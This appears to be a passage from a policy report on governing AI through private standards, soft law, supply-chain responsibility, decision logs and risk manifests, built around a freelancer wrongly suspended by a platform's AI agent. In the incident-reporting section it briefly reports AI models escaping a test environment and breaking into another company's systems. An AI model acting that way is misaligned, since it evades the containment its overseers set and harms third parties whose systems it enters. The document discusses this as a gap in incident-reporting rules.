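A product standard would require such a test. Suppose experienced reviewers assemble 1,000 past cases in which a suspension would have been wrong, and the standard allows the agent to suspend no more than ten of those accounts. Even with a 1% error rate, an agent that checks 500,000 blameless accounts in a year would wrongly suspend 5,000 people. A small test is also weak evidence, because an agent with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 300 cases. And an agent that does well on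 average may do badly with workers who write in a less common language, so the standard would need separate limits for different groups.

This makes product standards harder to agree on. Mueller and Yoo argue that regulators will struggle to set performance targets for AI because its risks are harder to quantify than air pollution. A private committee would have the same difficulty. Governments have mostly not set such targets. Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it, and the great majority specify a kind of test but not what counts as passing.

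A good test result would not be enough for the freelancer either, because the team running the agent could be ignoring appeals a few months after it passes. She needs the platform to meet both kinds of standard.

### Who sits on the committees

A country takes part in ISO and the IEC through a single national standards body, which sets its own rules on who may join. An independent expert or a workers' group cannot simply join the international committee. Consumer and civil society groups can apply for a liaison role, but it carries limited voting rights, so they mostly have to persuade others. Large companies often employ people to work full-time on standards, who can read every proposal and submit many of their own.

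The committees decide by consensus, which means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue, even if not everyone agrees. In Mueller and Yoo's example, civil society groups make up 15% of the participants and most of them object to a proposal. If nearly all of the other 85% support it and have made a genuine effort to resolve the objections, the committee could still declare consensus. A rule requiring consensus within each group of participants would prevent that.

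The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules, lets anyone join its mailing lists and meetings, while the Frontier Model Forum is a small alliance of leading AI companies. With so many bodies at work, AI standards have multiplied. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, cites a dataset of more than 1,400 and warns that companies no longer know which ones to follow. When dozens of standards are relevant to a platform, it can also choose the easiest one to meet.

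### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo nevertheless think private standards are the best option available, though they do not call them ideal. They argue that no arrangement can be fast, expert, democratic and cheap to enforce all at once, so it is fairer to compare standards with government regulation as it really works than to reject them for falling short of that. They compare the two approaches on architecture, participation, agility and scale. In their scheme, companies adopt standards voluntarily, while governments punish false claims of compliance and hold stricter regulation in reserve.

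Mueller and Yoo use "architecture" to mean that many bodies can try different solutions and let users choose. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the usual way of connecting devices to a local network, but Wi-Fi had better range and speed and won. A regulator who had chosen a standard early might have locked everyone into the worse technology. Mueller and Yoo concede that companies have little commercial reason to adopt some standards, such as those against discrimination, and may favour whichever body writes the weakest rules. They expect the threat of regulation, existing laws on discrimination and negligence, and the fear of a public backlash to limit this.

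Laptop makers follow the Wi-Fi standard without any pressure from a regulator, because a laptop that does not follow it cannot connect. A platform, however, saves money by ignoring a standard on appeals, so Wi-Fi is a poor guide to the freelancer's case.

The argument from participation is that people who build AI know more about it than officials do. Governments also struggle to hire them, since private salaries for new AI PhDs have reached $800,000. Mueller and Yoo admit that large firms can use this knowledge to steer a standard towards their own interests. The standard may raise costs for smaller rivals, or require something that a large firm has patented. They reply that chipmakers, cloud companies, model developers and app makers want different things and so restrain one another. That may protect a small AI company from a large one, but it does little for the freelancer, because all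 of these firms could be content with a cheap appeals process.

Agility is the advantage Mueller and Yoo illustrate best. EU legislators drafted the AI Act assuming that each system would serve a particular use, and had to rework it after ChatGPT came out. Private bodies can start work without waiting for a legislature, although writing a standard can still take years. They can also move too early. In the 1980s many governments backed an elaborate ISO plan for computer networks, but it lost to the simpler protocols of the internet, whose engineers approved a design only after seeing it work. Short deadlines for comments speed up the process but shut out groups with few staff.

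A company in any country can adopt a private standard and then build one system for many markets. But AI systems do not need to match across borders the way internet equipment does. Mueller and Yoo concede the most on scale, accepting that an agreement between governments would arguably harmonise rules better, since a private standard must give way wherever national law conflicts with it. They object that governments are too slow and divided to reach one. But rivalries between countries already affect private bodies too. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese companies expected their representatives to record proof of voting for the candidate from Huawei in a leadership election at a mobile phone standards body.

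### Declarations that take the place of rules

Mueller and Yoo think broad principles are a good first step but achieve little alone. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, thinks that adding more of them can do harm. Researchers had found 84 documents containing AI ethics principles by 2019, and governments have since added declarations at summits in Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Floridi compares this to printing money, because each declaration that nobody enforces lowers the value of the rest. Unlike the boy who cried wolf, the governments are giving true warnings, but companies learn that the warnings have no consequences. Politicians can present the declarations as progress, and campaigners use up their limited time helping to write them.

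Floridi does not oppose all soft law. He separates iterative soft law, which leads towards binding rules, from substitutive soft law, which takes their place. Decades of non-binding guidelines on data protection came before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and shaped its content, so they were iterative. He offers four indicators for telling the two apart while governments are still drafting a text. If the text has none of them, he considers it almost certainly substitutive.

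Floridi finds none of the four indicators in the New Delhi Declaration, which 88 countries and international organisations adopted in 2026. He calls the OECD principles arguably iterative but does not assess them against each indicator. The right-hand column gives that assessment.

| Indicator | New Delhi Declaration | OECD AI principles |
|---|---|---|
| A review mechanism or an expiry date | No | In practice, yes: the OECD revised them in 2024 |
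| A timetable for a binding instrument | No | No |
| Responsibilities for identifiable actors | No | Partly: by role, without naming anyone |
| Monitoring or reporting | No | Yes, through peer review |

Floridi describes the four indicators as necessary for a text to lead to binding law, which seems too strong. The OECD principles clearly satisfy only two, yet they influenced the EU's AI Act, and the Council of Europe's convention uses the OECD's definition of an AI system. The UN Guiding Principles on business also had no timetable for a binding instrument, but France and Germany still turned their main demand into statutes. A timetable probably helps, but a text without one can still lead to binding law.

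Floridi's evidence that declarations are losing force is also fairly thin. He relies on research into other warnings, such as tornado alerts, and on technology companies' failure to regulate themselves between 2004 and 2019, including through several initiatives that he advised or joined. He does not measure whether companies took later AI declarations less seriously than earlier ones. He also points to two unlawful government systems, Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare payments and the Dutch SyRI system for detecting welfare fraud, as examples of harm in countries with AI principles. Both were running before the OECD adopted its principles in 2019, so they are weak evidence that principles failed.

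His criticism applies less to ISO/IEC 42001 than to summit declarations, because a company can fail an audit. But it exposes a weakness in Mueller and Yoo's position, which relies on companies fearing regulation. Companies will stop fearing it if governments keep issuing warnings and never act, and Country C may be unable to make a credible threat at all. Floridi wants institutions that can impose consequences, and thinks a state or coalition with a very large market, or governments responding to a disaster, would be most likely to build them. Country C cannot arrange for such a state or coalition to act, and it would not want a disaster. Neither side explains who would make the platform follow the clause on appeals if the platform's own government took no interest.

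### How a voluntary text gains legal weight

Legislators can turn a voluntary standard into law by referring to it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. A law may require companies to follow a named standard, or it may treat following the standard as one way of meeting a legal duty, as the EU does. The EU has asked two European standards bodies to write "harmonised standards" for the AI Act. Once the EU publishes the reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow the standard get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume they meet the legal requirements it covers. A company may use another method, but it must then show that the method meets those requirements.

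As Schwab and colleagues explain, developers can rely on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not give them a presumption of conformity. Following a harmonised standard would, though none existed for general-purpose models by the end of July 2026.

If several countries refer to the same standard, companies face one set of requirements and nobody has to negotiate a treaty. Faveri and colleagues call this a form of regulatory interoperability. But referring to standards in law has drawbacks for democracy. If a law refers to the latest version of a standard, a private committee can change people's legal duties without a vote in parliament. People may also have to pay to read the rules. ISO/IEC 42001 costs 199 Swiss francs, about 250 US dollars when Mueller and Yoo checked in July 2025. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the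 public interest required access to four harmonised standards on toy safety, but ISO still sells most of its standards.

Trade law gives some international standards more weight. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments that regulate products must generally base their rules on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. Peru won a case against the EU in 2002 on these grounds. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for one species, but a voluntary international food standard let sellers of related fish use it with a qualifying word. A rule that follows an international standard is also presumed not to restrict trade unnecessarily, which gives country C a reason to copy such a standard when it regulates robots or medical devices. The agreement excludes services, though, so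 it probably would not cover the freelancer's platform.

Private law can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. A court deciding whether a company was negligent may treat compliance with a widely accepted standard as evidence of reasonable care, though not as proof. Buyers can also write a standard into their contracts. In Japan, a 2026 guideline on buying generative AI for government requires suppliers to pass checks before release and again after a major update to the model. The guideline is not legally enforceable, but a company has to comply if it wants to sell to the government.

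Guidance can also carry weight because of who issues it. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has published AI guidance for the financial companies it licenses. The guidance is formally soft law, but a company that ignores it risks losing its licence. One person Schwab and colleagues interviewed about Japan said that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI, and chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves despite early resistance from industry. These accounts come from interviews rather than measurements, but they suggest that a regulator's relationship with a company can matter more than the legal status of a document. Guidance will not have this force in country C if no authority there licenses or supervises the platform.

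### What twenty jurisdictions have written

Schwab and colleagues have made the best count so far of how much of this writing is legally binding. They examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Japan, Brazil, Kenya and Switzerland, that host no developer of the most advanced models and so must govern systems built elsewhere. They looked for provisions on general-purpose AI (models that can perform many different tasks) in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating systems, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents.

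By 30 July 2026 they had found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, containing 382 relevant provisions. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions addressed at least three of the four areas, so they largely agree on what needs rules. They agree much less on whether the rules should bind anyone:

| What they counted | Number | Share of all provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions in binding law | 85 | 22% |
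| Recommendations from bodies that hold enforcement powers | 55 | 14% |
| Recommendations that companies must follow or explain why not | 32 | 8% |

The rows can overlap and do not add up to the whole. The EU and Brazil together have more than half of the binding provisions, and ten jurisdictions have none of their own. Evaluation is especially weak, with only six of the 136 provisions in binding law. Financial regulators do better than most, with four of their guidance documents containing 15 of the 55 recommendations in the second row.

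The jurisdictions also disagree about what they are regulating. Only 42 of the 101 documents define general-purpose AI or something close to it, and only five of the twenty binding ones do. The EU and South Korea both set thresholds for the number of operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk above 10^25 operations. South Korea's threshold is 10^26, and a model must also meet two other conditions, on how advanced it is and how severe its risks are. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the EU's stricter duties but not South Korea's. The developer can satisfy both governments by following the EU's rules everywhere, but if it chose not to, a Korean regulator would have no comparable duty of its own to enforce.

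Both camps can use these results. Governments have taken up the same subjects without a treaty obliging them to, which supports the view that norms spread without one. But most of what they wrote is advice, as Floridi would predict. The counts measure what the documents require, not what companies do. Schwab and colleagues generally recorded one provision per section, so a long, vague document can score higher than a short, strict one. They also based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which makes the EU's coverage look more complete.

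### Agreeing on a baseline

Country C could join a standards committee and still have little influence over the result. Its delegates need money for travel, time to read drafts and enough technical knowledge to notice when a harmless-looking definition exempts a large company. Mueller and Yoo suggest stipends and technical help for groups that need them. The committee's founders could also publish the standard for free and require the consent of workers' representatives as a separate group. These measures cost little compared with treaty negotiations. Large companies will still have more staff working on the subject than anyone else, so a government should read a finished standard critically before writing it into law.

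Human rights are a harder problem because governments disagree about whether they should be the baseline at all, as the UN's Geneva dialogue showed. A technical committee cannot avoid the issue by keeping to numbers. Mueller and Yoo point out that anyone who writes a test for bias has to decide how much risk of discrimination is acceptable.

A standard can avoid part of the disagreement by specifying procedures. Governments that disagree about why a worker deserves an explanation can still agree that she should get one in writing, that a person should hear her appeal, and that there should be a deadline. The ILO's platform work convention already contains the first two in some form.

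But a platform can follow a fair procedure and still suspend people for unfair reasons. Suppose the government of country B tells the platform to suspend anyone who organises a strike. The platform could log each suspension, send the reason within a day, have an employee reject the appeal in nine days, and still pass its audit. To prevent this, the standard would need a list of forbidden grounds for suspension, and some governments would refuse to accept one.

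The states that do accept such a list can put it in their own laws, or in a treaty among themselves, and leave the shared standard to cover records, reasons and deadlines. Country C could then accept a foreign certificate as evidence that the platform keeps proper records and answers appeals on time, while its own courts decide whether the reason for suspending the freelancer was lawful.

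## Assigning responsibility and building it into the system

The sample clause on suspensions puts every duty on the platform. But other companies built much of the system that suspended the freelancer, and the platform may not know what went wrong.

### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this difficulty in a 1996 article on accountability in computerised societies. Many people usually contribute to a computer system, so when it harms someone, each can say they did only a small part of the work. Political theorists writing about governments had already called this the problem of many hands. One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its makers had reused old software, left out the hardware safety locks of earlier models and tested the machine poorly. Hospital staff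 had grown used to clearing error messages they did not understand.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, explains that blame normally requires someone who caused the harm and was at fault in doing so. When many hands are involved, the cause is hard to trace. The paper describes three other barriers: developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and software companies use their terms of service to escape liability for products they own. A support officer could combine all four in one email telling the freelancer that the agent made the decision, such errors happen, the model came from another company, and the terms of service rule out compensation.

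When everyone involved works for one company, its managers can at least order them to open their files, but nobody has that authority over a chain of separate companies. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the chain into model providers, fine-tuners who train the model further, integrators who build it into a product, and deployers. If the freelancer's platform bought its agent from an integrator that had built it on the model from country A, then three companies were involved in her suspension, not counting their own suppliers.

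Real chains can be much longer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces links among about 9,700 organisations, starting from 36 model developers and using public documents dated since November 2022. The map is incomplete because public documents leave out private deals.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that knowledge is also split among the companies along the chain. The model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how customers will use it. The integrator knows the industry but may not hear about everything the developer found in testing. The platform knows its workers and its own rules, but has to trust what others tell it about the rest. Some risks appear only when the parts are combined, even if each company made a reasonable choice.

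AI agents make responsibility even harder to assign because so many pieces of text can influence what they do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists an agent's standing instructions, the user's request, text the model has generated, and the effects of tools and other agents. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) notes that when users help design a system, others can later shift the blame to them. If the platform had once asked the freelancer to rate the agent's decisions, it could assign part of the responsibility to her, even though she is the victim, by saying that workers like her had helped to train the agent.

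### Control, knowledge or the cheapest fix

A regime can hold a company responsible because it controlled whatever went wrong, because it knew about the danger, or because it could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

Control is a good basis for assigning responsibility for the platform's own instructions. If the platform told the agent to suspend anyone with two complaints in a week, no other company could have changed that rule. Control works less well for errors in the model, because the provider decides how to train the model and the platform decides whether the agent may act without human approval, so both have some control over the outcome. A company could also try to avoid responsibility by giving the agent more freedom.

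Responsibility based on knowledge spares companies that could not have foreseen the harm. If the provider's tests showed that the model often mistakes slang from country C for threats, it should have warned its customers. But this approach can reward ignorance, since a provider that never tests the model on that slang has nothing to disclose. So the rule has to cover what a company ought to have found out. Reed and colleagues also point out that when one regulator requires a company to monitor its system, every other regulator can use the results as proof that the company knew about a problem. This gives companies a reason not to look closely.

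The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in a 1970 book on accident law that, to reduce the total cost of accidents and of preventing them, the law should put the cost on whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply, even if that party did nothing wrong in the ordinary sense. Suppose that the agent suspends 40,000 accounts a year, 5,000 of them wrongly, and the platform could catch the errors by paying someone $10 to check each suspension. The checks would cost $400,000 a year, while the provider would have to spend $2 million to remove the same errors by retraining its model, so the platform has the cheaper fix. But if 20 platforms have the same problem, their checks would cost $8 million a year, and retraining would be cheaper. No single platform could know this, but the provider might, as might a regulator that collected reports from all of them.

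Reed and colleagues would consider each company's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its ability to prevent harm, while keeping the regulated company that uses the AI primarily responsible. Microsoft funded their research, although their conclusion would extend regulation to more of the supply chain, including companies like Microsoft. The approach is fair, but a forum weighing all four factors after every mistake would work slowly. A standard can reduce much of this work by assigning each company particular tasks in advance. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, argues that clarifying which company handles which function is one of the main uses of AI standards. Contracts could also assign these tasks in theory, but suppliers guard their secrets and customers do not always know what to ask for.

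Whatever the companies agree among themselves, the platform should answer to the freelancer. It chose to use the agent, and it is the only company in the chain that she has dealt with. If she had to work out who was at fault before she could complain to anyone, she would probably give up. The platform can then try to recover its costs from its suppliers, under their contracts or the law on defective products.

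### Who answers inside a company

A single company also has many hands. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses this in Commitment 8, which applies to companies that sign the code and whose models carry systemic risk. They agree to assign four responsibilities for managing that risk. The code lets each company adapt the arrangement, but it describes one version that it presumes to be good enough:

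| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise the company's risk management | A committee of the board, or an independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives in charge of research or products, and managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Help with risk management and check how it is going | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products |
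| Assurance | Tell the board whether the company's risk management is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

Suppose the head of product has promised customers a new model by June, and a safety test in May gives a worrying result. The head of product is responsible for the risk but also wants to keep the promise. The chief risk officer isn't responsible for the launch and can argue for a delay. An auditor can tell the board whether the company followed its own procedures, and the board's committee can question all of them. If something goes wrong in July, each of them is accountable for a different part of what happened. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements.

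Signatories also agree to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and not to retaliate against employees who report risks to the authorities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a checklist for assigning the four responsibilities, which it found to be the part of the commitment that most needed clarification. It also notes that the commitment reflects good practice in other safety-critical industries.

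Job titles prove little by themselves, because a company can appoint a chief risk officer and then ignore her. Reed and colleagues cite a review by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which found that many online services did not even say clearly who was responsible for the risk assessments required by a 2023 safety law. Commitment 8 would prevent that, but it does not settle what a model provider owes to an integrator or a platform.

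### From lex informatica to default settings

Regulators can also make rules about the system itself. In 1998, the American law professor Joel Reidenberg used the term lex informatica for the rules that technology imposes on computer networks. He thought they were emerging in a similar way to lex mercatoria, the shared customs under which medieval merchants traded across borders. Technical protocols and default settings determined what information people could send, see or keep. These rules applied wherever the network reached, and software could prevent people from breaking them. Reidenberg urged governments to pay more attention to the engineers who wrote them.

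A year later, Lawrence Lessig's book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* popularised the phrase "code is law". Lessig described four forces that constrain people: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which online means code. A speed limit is a law that drivers can break and then contest in court, while a speed bump is architecture and allows no appeal. Mueller and Yoo cite both writers in support of governing AI through standards. But Lessig's book was at least as much a warning that governments and companies can use code to control people who never notice that anyone has made a rule.

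Article 25 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires an organisation that decides how to use personal data to build in suitable safeguards both when it plans a system and while it runs it. By default, the system may use only the data it needs for each purpose. In 2023 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €345 million, partly under this article, because child users' accounts were public by default, which was a breach whether or not it had harmed a particular child.

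Article 25 binds the organisation that uses the data, but the GDPR only encourages software makers to consider data protection when designing their products. A platform that bought a badly designed agent would therefore be responsible for it. Reed and colleagues conclude that companies using agents must place technical limits on what an agent can do, because reviewing its decisions afterwards is not enough. The platform could, for example, let the agent hide an account for 24 hours but not close it.

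Australia began with advice in 2018, when its eSafety Commissioner launched Safety by Design, an initiative that asks companies to take responsibility for safety, give users more control and be open about their methods. The commissioner later gained the power to require companies to explain how they meet a set of basic safety expectations, although the expectations themselves are not directly enforceable. In 2023 the commissioner fined X A$610,500 for failing to answer some questions about child sexual abuse material. Country C could also legally require companies to explain how they meet its design standards, without making the standards themselves enforceable.

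Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code sets 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use. Under the code, services should switch off location tracking by default and should not nudge children into weakening their privacy settings. Companies had until September 2021 to comply. That August, YouTube said it would turn off autoplay by default for teenagers, and TikTok said it would stop sending them notifications late in the evening. Both companies made these changes well beyond Britain, although pressure from American politicians may also have played a part. One country's design rule can evidently help people elsewhere, but companies can still use different settings in other countries. Such rules can also conflict with other laws. California passed a similar code in 2022, and a federal appeals court found in 2024 that the code's requirement to report on potentially harmful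 content probably violated the right to free speech.

### Logs, identifiers and appeal buttons

The design rules most useful to the freelancer cover what records a system keeps and how people can object to its decisions.

A decision log lets a forum find out what the agent did and on what evidence. Each time the agent acts, the software records the time, the account, the rule, the evidence, the action and the name of anyone who approved it. Each entry can also contain a digital fingerprint of the previous one, which makes later changes visible. Even a tamper-proof log can omit the evidence that mattered or record the wrong thing. Reed and colleagues warn that a language model will produce a plausible explanation of its reasoning that need not be true. The log should therefore contain the messages the agent read and the tools it used, regardless of how the agent explained its action. A complete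 log may hold thousands of private messages, which creates a privacy risk.

Version records show which model, agent, instructions and settings were in use on a given day, which helps a forum find out whether a change in the system caused the error. They fail if the platform logs the model as "latest version" or if the provider changes the model without renaming it. Under the EU code, developers keep a description of each model's design, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release. They need not keep a working copy of the model, and nobody can repeat the decision without one.

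An identifier for an AI agent works much like a number plate. A registry checks who operates the agent and issues a digital credential, which the agent presents whenever it uses another company's service. If 40 complaints about the freelancer arrived in one night, identifiers could show that a single rival's agent had sent them all. But someone could steal a credential or register it to a shell company, and an agent might pass the work to other agents that have no credential. A platform that refuses every agent without an identifier would also shut out some honest users.

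Provenance marks help establish where an image, recording or text came from. One method attaches a signed history to the file, and another hides a watermark in the content. The AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. If a client supports a complaint with a fake screenshot of an abusive message, a mark could reveal that an AI system generated the screenshot. But taking a new screenshot may remove the signed history, and editing can damage a watermark, so the absence of a mark does not show that an image is genuine.

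An appeal button should take the worker from the suspension notice to a person who can see the evidence and restore the account. The regulator can also use the results of appeals to decide where to look. If reviewers reverse 30% of appealed suspensions in one language and 5% in the others, the agent probably has a problem with that language. Some buttons are useless because they are inside the account that the worker can no longer open. Others lead to a reviewer who approves whatever the agent recommended. A small number of appeals may mean that the agent is accurate or that workers can't find the button.

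Incident notices help authorities discover whether the same failure is happening elsewhere. Under Commitment 9 of the EU code, a model developer must report the harm, the victims, the chain of events and its own response, and later add an analysis of the cause. The deadline for the first report runs from the day when the developer learns of its model's involvement:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
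|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer must update the report at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, then submit a final report within 60 days. But the provider in country A may never hear about the freelancer. Even if it does, it may decide that one lost account is not serious enough to report, and 5,000 such cases on 20 platforms could go unnoticed in the same way.

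The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes these reports as an early warning system that also makes providers, and to some extent users, take responsibility. The Commission wants the reports to fit the OECD's common framework, which would help regulators in different countries compare them. By July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

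The rules also have gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

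### A risk manifest

Before the platform buys an agent, it needs to know what the agent is for, how the integrator tested it and where it fails. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every AI system come with a "risk manifest", a file in a standard format that other software can read. The paper compares it to the nutrition label on food.

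The main example is a fictional tool that ranks job applications for recruiters. The manifest gives the tool's version and a fingerprint of its model, states its purpose and forbids fully automated hiring decisions. It also covers training data, accuracy, fairness, energy use, privacy and security. It lists the metrics the company will monitor after release and specifies that, if the tool fails, it will stop ranking people and only summarise their applications. The file also includes a digital signature and references to audit reports.

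The tool narrowly passes two fairness tests. Its chance of identifying a qualified candidate may differ between men and women by at most five percentage points, and the actual gap is four. It might, for example, identify 80% of the qualified men and 76% of the qualified women. It must also select candidates from the least favoured age group at 80% or more of the rate for the most favoured group, and it selects them at 82%. A regulator that allowed a gap of only three points between men and women could read the same file and reject the tool. Wasi and colleagues want the manifest to work this way, with evidence in a common format and each country setting its own limits.

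The example also shows what country C could gain. The manifest lists the EU, the United States and Bangladesh as places where the company offers the tool. But the training data came only from the EU and the United States, and the test data only from the EU. A regulator in Bangladesh could see within seconds that nobody had tested the tool on Bangladeshi applicants. Yet the field for known gaps in the data lists only people with unusual educational backgrounds, so regulators still depend on the candor of the people who fill in the manifest.

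Wasi and colleagues accept that a signature can prove that nobody has altered the figures, but not that the figures were true to begin with. A developer could choose an easy test, or tune the system to pass the required tests without making it safer. Wasi and colleagues would let independent auditors repeat the tests. Some entries would still be hard to judge, such as the example's statement that a human is involved in each decision, which could mean ten minutes of careful reading or one click.

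A manifest describes a system in general, so the freelancer would need the decision log to find out why the agent suspended her. Wasi and colleagues have also not yet shown that companies would adopt manifests or that manifests would reduce harm.

### The precedent of software ingredients

Wasi and colleagues base much of their hope on the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software. In December 2021, security researchers revealed a dangerous flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool that programmers had built into a huge number of products. Many organisations did not know whether they were using it, but those with a list of components could search it to find out.

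The US government had already started to promote these lists. After hackers entered several government networks through an update to software from the company SolarWinds, President Biden ordered stronger security rules in May 2021 for the software that the government buys. Two months later the Commerce Department published the minimum contents of a list, which include the supplier, name and version of each component, and which components depend on which others. Because the American government is such a large customer, many suppliers prepared to produce lists even though no treaty required them to, and free tools for making the lists became common.

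But the precedent is weaker than Wasi and colleagues suggest. In 2022 the White House budget office allowed government departments to ask suppliers for lists of software components but did not require them to. In January 2026 it withdrew the government-wide rules on software security and left the matter to each department. By contrast, American law has required the lists for internet-connected medical devices since 2023, and an EU law will require them for most products with digital elements from December 2027. Government purchasing can quickly create a format and tools for the lists, but a later government can reverse the policy.

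A bill of materials is also easier to get right than a manifest for an AI agent, because anyone with access to a product can check whether it contains version 2.14 of Log4j, while an agent's fairness depends on the test. Wasi and colleagues expect large public buyers to require manifests within one or two years, the major cloud companies to agree on a format within about three, and ISO and the IEC perhaps to ratify it after four or five. This seems optimistic, since by their own account the main international standard for information security took about a decade to spread widely.

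### Tracing the freelancer's suspension

A standard for platforms could divide the work in the freelancer's case like this:

| Who | What they owe | Record that could reveal a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider in country A | Tests in the languages it sells for, and warnings about weaknesses and changes | Test results, version history, notices to customers |
| Integrator | A new test of the agent after every change to the model | Dated test reports |
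| Platform in country B | Fair rules, human review, written reasons and a real appeal | Decision log, settings, appeal file |
| Client who complained | Honest evidence | The complaint, the origin of any images, and the identifier of any agent that sent it |

Suppose that the freelancer, a designer, told a client that she would "kill the old logo by Friday". An investigator later puts together this record from all three companies:

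| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Provider releases version 4.2 of the model and warns customers that it judges threats differently |
| 4 March | Integrator moves the agent from version 4.1 to 4.2 without a new test |
| 9 March, 14:02 | Agent gives the message a threat score of 0.93, above the platform's limit of 0.90, and suspends the account |
| 10 March | Freelancer appeals |
| 12 March | Reviewer sees the score but not the message, and rejects the appeal |

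The same model can give different answers to the same question, so the investigator runs each version on the message 100 times. Version 4.1 scores it above the limit twice, and version 4.2 does so 95 times, so the update almost certainly caused the high score. The provider gave a proper warning, although it may still have to explain why the new version handles figures of speech so badly. The integrator ignored the warning. The platform let the agent suspend people without approval and gave too little information to its reviewer, who could have prevented most of the harm by reading one sentence.

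Without the version history, the investigator would have tested whatever model the agent was using by then. If the provider had already fixed the problem in version 4.3, the agent would have passed, and the platform could have said that it worked perfectly.

The investigator also needed records from several countries. A regulator in country C cannot simply order the provider in country A to hand over its test results. But it could allow the platform to operate in C only if the platform's suppliers agree to produce certain records on request. The EU can ask directly because model providers want to sell there. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose AI on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

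### Political choices that look technical

The platform's limit of 0.90 determines how many innocent people lose their income so that the platform can remove more abusive ones. At 0.95, the agent would have left the freelancer alone but also missed some real threats. Nobody voted on the number, and the workers probably do not know it exists.

In a 2018 article, Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger of the University of California, Berkeley, object to what they call governance-by-design. They argue that technical fixes are often too broad and tend to promote one value at the expense of others. After the disputed presidential election of 2000, for example, many American states bought touchscreen voting machines that helped disabled people vote unaided, but some of the machines kept no paper record that officials could recount. Mulligan and Bamberger add that regulators rarely have the expertise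 to notice such trade-offs, that companies and committees make many of the decisions in private, and that people stop thinking of a choice as a decision once it is part of a product.

Similar decisions arise in AI safety. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (Kutterer and Karathanasis, 2025), an analysis of a draft of the EU's code, is subtitled "Hidden Policy Choices". In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that companies have to decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing. The AI Office can demand their documents and run its own tests, but nothing requires companies to disclose that these were choices.

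Mueller and Yoo defend private standards on the grounds that no real alternative is ideal either. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks a parliament should write every technical rule, but it does not really answer Mulligan and Bamberger's worry that the public will not notice there was anything to decide.

Wasi and colleagues would use the law to define what is acceptable and technical standards to define how companies demonstrate it. This would help, but the two are hard to keep separate. Their own example reports fairness by gender and age but not by ethnicity or disability. Whoever designs the reporting form therefore influences which kinds of discrimination a regulator will see.

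Martino Lena proposes a public list of the decisions every developer has to make, which would show what each company chose without forcing them all to choose the same thing. This deals well with secrecy, but it leaves the decisions with the companies, so a legislature would still have to take over the most important ones.

A design rule that builds automatic suspension into the software removes that decision from discussion, while one that requires a log and an appeal makes the decision easier to challenge. Mulligan and Bamberger recommend using regulation by design with restraint, giving priority to human rights, and making the policy decisions in public. The platform could start by publishing its 0.90 limit, the number of wrongful suspensions and missed threats it expects at that limit, and the name of the manager who chose it. Workers could then dispute the limit as they would any other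 rule.

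## Checking whether companies meet the standard

Even if the platform publishes its suspension limit and expected number of mistakes, the figures may be wrong. The methods for checking them differ mainly in how much they depend on trusting the company. The table starts with the method that depends on this most.

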